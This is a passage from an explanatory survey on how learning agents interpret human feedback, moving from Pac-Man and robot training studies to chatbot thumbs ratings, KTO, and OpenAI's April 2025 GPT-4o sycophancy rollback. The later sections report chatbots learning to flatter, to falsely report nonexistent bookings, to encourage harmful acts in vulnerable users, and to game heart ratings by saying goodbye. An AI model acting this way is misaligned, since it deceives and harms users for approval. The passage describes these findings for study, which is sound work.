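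The agent never adds up labels along a route, so praise for each step cannot create a positive circuit. The main weakness is the assumption that mistakes are independent. A teacher who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again, and five wrong labels reduce a good move's probability to 1.4 per cent.

Griffith and colleagues tested the rule with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labelled every move correctly, policy shaping achieved 77 per cent of the largest possible improvement in Pac-Man, compared with 54 per cent when the program added the feedback to the game's reward. When the teacher labelled half the moves and 80 per cent of those labels were correct, policy shaping achieved 13 per cent in Pac-Man and 22 per cent in Frogger, compared with 17 and 5 per cent for adding the feedback to the reward. Policy shaping had an advantage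 in these tests because the researchers gave the program the teacher's true accuracy but tuned the other methods for a perfect teacher.

### Telling teachers what silence means

The rule ignores silence unless the designer gives it a meaning. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested several meanings with 26 volunteers, who on average stayed silent for 30 per cent of the moves.

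The volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised judging its moves on one video of the game. They pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action", and the researchers told them nothing about silence. The researchers then assigned them to two groups of 13, keeping the groups as similar as possible in playing skill, amount of feedback and share of positive feedback. Both groups judged two more videos under the same open instruction, and only then did each group receive a new one:

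- **Silence means good.** Pac-Man will take silence to mean that it made no mistake. Press "bad" whenever it could have done better, and "correct" only when you are sure that it took the best action.
- **Silence means bad.** Pac-Man will take silence to mean that it could have done better. Press "correct" when it acts reasonably well, and "bad" only when you are sure that it made a serious mistake.

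Both groups then judged the same two videos again, flipped left to right to look new. Everyone therefore judged the same moves under both an open instruction and a specific one. This allows a better comparison than live training, where each agent makes different moves.

For each set of labels, the researchers trained new agents for 1,000 games and averaged their scores. All the agents would eventually have learned to play perfectly, so a higher average means faster learning.

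| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Program that knew one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

People were better teachers than the program. The program labelled a move wrong whenever it would have chosen a different one, even if the move also led to a win, while people accepted several ways of winning.

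Telling people that silence means good removed much of their advantage. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may naturally use silence as approval and that instructions disturb the habit. But that instruction also changed when people pressed the keys. They no longer pressed "correct" for a reasonably good move, and they now pressed "bad" for a slightly imperfect one. Policy shaping has only two labels, so it would count that "bad" as heavily as one for running into a ghost. Under the other instruction, people pressed "correct" for reasonable moves and "bad" for serious mistakes, which suits the algorithm better. The change in how people used the keys could explain the drop in scores, whatever people naturally mean by silence.

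The researchers also varied how the program interpreted silence. With labels people gave under the open instruction, agents learned faster on both boards when the program counted each silence as "correct". This was also true when people had been told that silence means bad, so counting silence as "correct" worked better than following the instruction.

This result is probably due more to the videos than to the teachers. Cederborg and colleagues had made the videos by playing the game themselves, so most moves were better than random. They also trained agents without any teacher feedback, and those trained with every move labelled good did significantly better than those trained with every move labelled bad. Counting silence as approval helped at least partly because it directed the agent towards moves a competent player had made.

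This may also explain why Cederborg and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Loftin and colleagues' finding that silent trainers more often disapprove. Suppose that 80 per cent of an agent's moves are good and that a trainer is twice as likely to stay silent after a bad move as after a good one. Silence then lowers the probability that a move was good from 80 to 67 per cent, so the move was still probably good. If only 20 per cent of moves are good early in training, silence lowers the probability to 11 per cent. The meaning of silence therefore depends on both the trainer's habits and how often the agent is right, which changes during the session as the agent learns.

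The scores also look more precise than they are. The confidence intervals treat each training run as a separate observation, but each instruction about silence had only 13 teachers, with 30 runs per teacher. The comparison between the two specific instructions is fair in one important respect, because both groups received them at the same stage. Comparisons with the open instruction are less secure because it always came first.

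### Praise that fades as the agent improves

Many trainers praise an action while the agent is learning it and stop once the agent does it reliably. A model that assumes the trainer's habits are fixed would wrongly count this silence as evidence against the action. Suppose it has learned that a trainer rewards 90 per cent of the actions they think right and punishes 10 per cent of those they think wrong, with an error rate of 5 per cent. The trainer rewards a new action five times, then stops because they are satisfied. After eight silences, the program would estimate only a 29 per cent chance that the action is right.

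MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that trainers judge an action against the agent's current policy. They model this kind of feedback with the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a, and V(s) is the expected return from following the current policy.

Suppose three actions have Q values of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent always takes the worst one, V is 0, so the middle action has an advantage of 5 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to always take the best action, V is 10, and the middle action has an advantage of −5. The best action also deserves less praise as the agent chooses it more often. If the agent chooses it half the time and the worst action otherwise, the best action has an advantage of 5. This falls to 1 when the agent chooses it 90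 per cent of the time, and to 0 at 100 per cent.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give feedback like this by having online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing the green ones. They told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Workers rated every step with a slider from −50, marked as a mild electric shock, to 50, marked as treats.

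The dog ignored the feedback. It behaved according to its label in the first two attempts, and in the third, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the ratings for the third attempt's first step, which was the same for everyone.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had behaved badly before and to punish it otherwise. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01). This is better evidence than a fall in the amount of feedback, because tiredness could make trainers press less but would give them no reason to punish what other trainers reward.

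However, the results do not match the advantage function closely. An alright dog that took the alright route again was following its policy exactly, so its advantage was 0, yet it received the most negative average rating. The good dog had become worse, so it should have received more punishment than the alright one, but their ratings did not differ significantly. People may have compared the step partly with the best route and partly with the dog's past behavior, or they may have lost patience with an alright dog that had ignored feedback on two attempts.

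### Learning from the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each piece of feedback f as an estimate of the advantage. If θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) for the probability of the chosen action and α for the learning rate, the update is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent trying likely actions more often and so getting more feedback on them.

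For example, an agent might either go forward or stay, with a probability π = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) of going forward, where θ is its only parameter. When it goes forward, the fraction in the update simplifies to 1 − π. With α = 1 and θ = 0, the agent goes forward half the time, and a reward of +1 for doing so raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62 per cent. If the probability is already 90 per cent, the same reward raises it only to 91 per cent.

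When the trainer is silent, f is 0 and the agent's behavior doesn't change, so a trainer can stop praising a learned action without the agent unlearning it. A TAMER agent whose reward model learns from silent steps as examples of zero reward would gradually lower its prediction for that action.

MacGlashan and colleagues proved that COACH reaches a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, if feedback equals Q(s, a) minus any amount that is the same for all actions in that state. Feedback therefore does not have to equal the advantage exactly. A trainer who gives Q itself, without fading, also satisfies this condition. But the condition still requires people to judge long-term consequences correctly on average, and the proof cannot show that they do.

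MacGlashan and colleagues also tested a real-time version on a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the researchers, gave +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. The program applied feedback to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to its actions before that. The weight halved about every half second for +1 and −1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence with one press.

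With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones, such as following a ball, but failed at two that the trainer built up from parts. In one of these, the trainer used the ball to lead the robot to a cylinder and then gave +4 for the whole approach. TAMER could not spread credit over such a long sequence, so the comparison tests how the algorithms credit past actions as well as how they interpret feedback. It also involves only one trainer, who knew how COACH worked.

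In another demonstration, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach a TAMER robot to stay still near the ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it moved forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying. For example, if the robot had predicted 4 for staying and 3 for moving, a new example worth 1 could lower the prediction for staying to 2.5. Under COACH, by contrast, any reward for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

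### Reward and punishment as communication

COACH still assumes that trainers supply a quantity, though a relative one. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked whether people intend a quantity at all. They compared a learner that tries to maximize reward with one that treats feedback as a clue to what the teacher wants. Positive circuits, which are loops that earn a net reward, can show which learner people have in mind. Praise for every correct step clearly tells the second learner what the teacher wants, but it can lead a far-sighted reward maximizer to walk in loops.

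In the task, a dog on a grid of nine tiles had to go up a path and then right into a house, without entering a garden of four tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from −1 (an electric shock) to +1 (treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

Thirty-six of the 39 created at least one positive circuit. To find circuits that mixed praise and punishment, Ho and colleagues used people's opinions on questions such as whether a dog would prefer two scoldings and three praises to nothing, so identifying these circuits did not depend on an arbitrary number for each kind of feedback. On the numerical scale, a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden earned an average of 1.20. In a repeat with 80 people, half could give only physical feedback, such as taps and biscuits, and half could give only words. Positive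 circuits appeared for 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

People meant different things by their feedback. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it walked in the wrong direction, as if they were teaching it where it was allowed to be. A program that treats every reward as a sign of a correct move would misinterpret the second group's rewards.

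In the second set of experiments, people trained a single dog that the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of the feedback it received. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days of game time, people still gave an average of 0.43 for correct moves along the path. Their praise had fallen by about 0.05 a day. This decline partly supports COACH's account, but praise remained positive even though the advantage of those moves had been 0 for a week.

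The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used agents that actually learned. Two of the six learning programs inferred the intended behaviour from the feedback, and four maximised the feedback itself. People taught all six to stay on the path, but generally only the two that read feedback as a message learned to finish the task. The other four often walked back and forth collecting praise, and people did not respond by praising them less than the first two. The result was similar when the agents never acted at random, and when the learner was a child who had to cross a room without dirtying the carpet.

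In simulations, all six reward-maximising programs learned the task from a teacher that rewarded reaching the house and punished entering the garden or walking backwards. People could have used this strategy but generally did not, even with a bonus at stake.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people are strongly biased towards using feedback as communication. The experiments clearly show that people do not teach as if the learner were a far-sighted reward maximiser. It is less certain that they are communicating, because a teacher who thought the dog was myopic would also praise each correct step, which would train a myopic dog well. None of the six programs was myopic. Adding one would show whether designers need a program that reasons about the teacher's intentions, or whether setting γ to 0 is enough.

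### Choosing an interpretation

Each way of reading feedback depends on a different assumption about the trainer.

| Feedback is read as | Effect of silence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to collect over time | Counts as 0 | Praise for each step creates positive circuits |
| A score for one action (TAMER) | Counts as 0, or no update | Weaker praise lowers the score of a learned action |
| A label, right or wrong (policy shaping) | None, unless the designer assigns one | The trainer repeats the same mistake |
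| Evidence that depends on the trainer's habits | Counts for or against the action | The habits change or the program misjudges them |
| A comparison with current behaviour (COACH) | No change | The trainer keeps praising a merely passable action |

Treating feedback as a quantity to maximise makes sense when the trainer's reward is the goal, as with Cobot, which was meant to please its users. It also lets a trainer reward only a distant result and leave the agent to work out how to reach it, which agents using policy shaping or TAMER cannot do from that reward alone. When trainers comment on individual actions, the evidence favours the other interpretations of feedback.

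The choice among those is less clear, because no experiment here compared them all with the same trainers. A designer who knows little about the trainers could start with a method that ignores silence, and record each silent step separately from a true 0 to check later whether silence followed good or bad actions. The designer could also tell trainers what silence means, but Cederborg and colleagues' results suggest testing the instruction first, since it can also change what trainers mean by the buttons. Zhang and colleagues' cursor avoids the problem by collecting a rating at every step, but it also records ratings when nobody is paying attention.

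Later psychological research supports the idea that people look for messages in punishment. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. If trainers think the same way about agents, they may see no reason to press harder or more often after a serious mistake, even though a program that adds up presses relies on them doing so. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that people think different types of punishment send different messages, and that some of these messages are better than others at changing behaviour. They distinguished punishments aimed at an action from those aimed at the person. Both studies concern punishment between people, so it is unclear whether trainers want to make similar distinctions with an agent, but a single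 punishment key does not let them.

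## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots

Chatbots such as ChatGPT let users rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. According to OpenAI's April 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, these ratings help train the models behind ChatGPT, so a user who presses a button can become a trainer. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the chatbot's next response. The policy is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

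Developers gather ratings from many users and train a later version of the chatbot on them, so a user's press does not change the chatbot immediately. Unlike someone who taught Nexi or the maze robot, a chatbot's user cannot see what their feedback did and correct it.

### Users and paid raters

Chatbot users who act as trainers have read no instructions about what a thumbs-up means, and they may not know that it can train a model. One person presses it because an answer was correct, another because it was kind, and a third to say thank you.

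Users also choose when to press the buttons, and most hardly ever do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the "love" reaction in Meta's chatbot, a heart that users can add to a response by holding a finger on it. About one message in 1,000 receives a heart, whereas Cobot received about one reward or punishment for every 20 actions. The hearts are concentrated in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonds with the chatbot, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from a few kinds of conversation and from the people who like to give hearts.

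Developers have traditionally relied on paid raters, who judge responses according to written guidelines. An employer can test these raters before hiring them, compare their answers and drop anyone who ignores the guidelines. Han and colleagues object that such raters express preferences researchers defined, which may differ from what users want. Users know best whether an answer suited them, but raters with time and instructions to check the facts are better judges of whether it was true.

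Paid raters are also harder to manipulate than users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages can reveal that the user is lonely, angry or easily persuaded, and a model can learn to respond differently to such people.

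### Learning from separate good and bad labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually requires comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed a method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and usually feel losses more strongly.

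KTO adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. For a response y to a prompt x, it first calculates

r = ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives that response and π₀(y|x) is the probability that a fixed reference model does, usually the model as it was before this training. If training has made the response more likely, r is positive. The method then compares r with a reference point z₀, which measures how far the current model has moved from the reference model overall. The value of the response is

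v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if its label is good, and

v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if its label is bad,

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average of λ − v over all the labelled responses, with λ standing for λ_D or λ_U as appropriate. The model can lower it by making good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. If it does this crudely, by drifting a long way from the reference model, z₀ rises too and the loss on the good responses does not improve. The number β sets how quickly the value levels off, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 0.1 usually works well.

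The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much a good label counts against a bad one. With n_D good labels and n_U bad ones, the recommended weights satisfy

1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5.

Suppose a chatbot has received 90 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. If λ_D is 1, λ_U should be between 6 and 9, and the developer chooses 8. The current model is 20 times as likely as the reference model to give a certain response, so r is about 3. With z₀ = 1 and β = 0.1, σ(0.2) is 0.55. If the response has a thumbs-up, its loss is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. If it has a thumbs-down, its loss is 8 × 0.55 = 4.4, and training pushes its probability down eight times as hard as a thumbs-up would push it up. The weight of 8 keeps the 90 good labels from dominating the 10 bad ones, whereas the larger penalties for the maze robot were a way to keep it from gaining reward by going in loops.

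The method is named after Kahneman and Tversky, but its default weights treat losses and gains equally. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues got better results when the good labels had at least as much total weight as the bad ones, probably because most tests of language models reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. They suggest giving bad labels more weight for purposes such as preventing toxic text.

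They also tried several values of λ_D on a data set with equal numbers of good and bad labels, keeping λ_U at 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two standard tests.

| λ_D | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Counting each bad label twice as much as a good one (λ_D = 0.5) lowered the reasoning test score by 22 points. But a λ_D of 1.33, within the recommended range, also lowered it by 7 points. The range is a starting point for tuning and does not guarantee a good result.

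KTO matched or beat a leading method that learns from comparisons in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still beat that method after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the labels marking answers as good. *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on KTO partly because KTO tolerates unequal numbers of good and bad labels.

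However, the labels in these experiments did not come from product users. The researchers mostly split existing comparisons, counting the preferred response as good and the other as bad, which they call "a naive assumption". KTO also gives little weight to a label that strongly contradicts the current model. This limits the effect of accidental presses, but it may also limit the effect of a rare and important correction.

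### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

Williams and colleagues used KTO to test what a chatbot would learn when it could win users' approval by harmful means. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations rated especially good or bad, then collected new conversations with the updated version. They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings.

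| Conversation | What tended to earn approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To report a booking that did not exist, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
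| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking case resembles Nexi's lost object. The user cannot see the tool's error message, so they give a thumbs-up to a booking they believe exists, and the program attaches that thumbs-up to a false report.

The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly change.

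Two remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety data improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped reporting false bookings and instead discouraged people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

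These experiments show what can happen when a chatbot is trained on exploitable ratings, but they do not measure how many real users would give such ratings. The researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions so that harmful responses would earn approval, and they describe the advice task as unrealistic. They did not test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

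About five months after that study appeared, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. The release began on 24 April 2025 and reached everyone the next day. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI gave its explanation in two posts. In the first, dated 29 April, OpenAI described the withdrawn model as overly flattering and agreeable, and wrote that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

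The second post also gave a possible cause. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Neither post gives the weights of the signals or compares the model with one trained without the new signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

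OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so part of the final check relied on the same kind of judgement that had shaped the training.

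Afterwards, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good
- add tests for sycophancy
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

In the first post, OpenAI had also said that it was revising how it collected and used feedback, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The remedies in the two posts concerned how feedback was weighted and how the finished model was checked. Neither post proposed telling users what pressing a button does, so users remained as unprepared to act as trainers as before.

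### What reporters found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They too report that the company traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. This confirms that OpenAI reached that diagnosis internally, but not that the diagnosis is correct.

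The investigation also complicates OpenAI's account. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. A reward signal introduced in the April update cannot explain the earlier version's behaviour. Earlier use of thumbs data, which the first post mentions, might have contributed, but so might something else.

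### Turning hearts into reward at Meta

Han and colleagues at Meta provide better evidence on the weight of user ratings, because they changed that weight and tested the results on users. They chose hearts as the rating partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. This link was slightly stronger for hearts than for thumbs-up. It does not show that earning hearts brings people back, since someone who already likes the chatbot is likely to both give hearts and return.

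The researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability that a response would receive a heart. Every response without one counted as 0, whether the user had disliked it, liked it silently or not read it. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised the share of hearted responses to 10 per cent of the million training examples. Without a correction, this inflates the predictions, so a response with a true chance of 0.2 per cent would get a prediction of about 18 per cent. The ranking of responses stays the same. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average prediction correlated closely with the change in hearts in each version's live tests (r = 0.95).

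They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a reward model for helpfulness and 0.3 on one for safety, both trained on paid raters' judgements. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No hearts | Moderate | Aggressive |
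|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts received in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 9.7 per cent increase is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one user can send many.

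The program exploited the signal by saying goodbye. People tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. This is a failure of credit assignment, because a user may give a heart for a whole helpful conversation but the program credits it to the last message.

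The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Meta's results make OpenAI's explanation more plausible. In the aggressive version, helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but its share of the total weight fell from 70 to 54 per cent, and the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. Adding a signal can therefore weaken the others even if nobody reduces their weights. The experiment supports this general mechanism but cannot establish what happened to GPT-4o, because Meta used hearts and no negative ratings, and did not measure sycophancy. To limit the side effects, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also scores high on helpfulness, instead of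 adding the two scores.

### Approval before the consequences

According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), human feedback still had a central role in training chatbots by 2026, although developers were also using synthetic data generated from written principles. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, studied conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to look for what they call disempowerment potential. This is the risk that a conversation will leave a user with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect the user's own values. Examples include confirming that someone is the victim of a conspiracy and writing every message in someone's romantic relationship. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

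Among rated interactions, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This is evidence from real users that approval can favour the kind of responses Williams and colleagues had simulated. However, the ratings come from the minority of users who chose to give them, and a language model classified the interactions. The finding also does not show that training on the ratings made Claude worse. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may simply want to hand decisions over.

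TAMER relied on trainers who could foresee the consequences of a move, but chatbot users often cannot foresee the consequences of a reply. Some people in the study sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have recorded only their first impression. Developers could wait for later signs of satisfaction, such as whether people return, but these can also mislead. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in OpenAI's trial were more likely to come back daily to the GPT-4o version that the company later withdrew.
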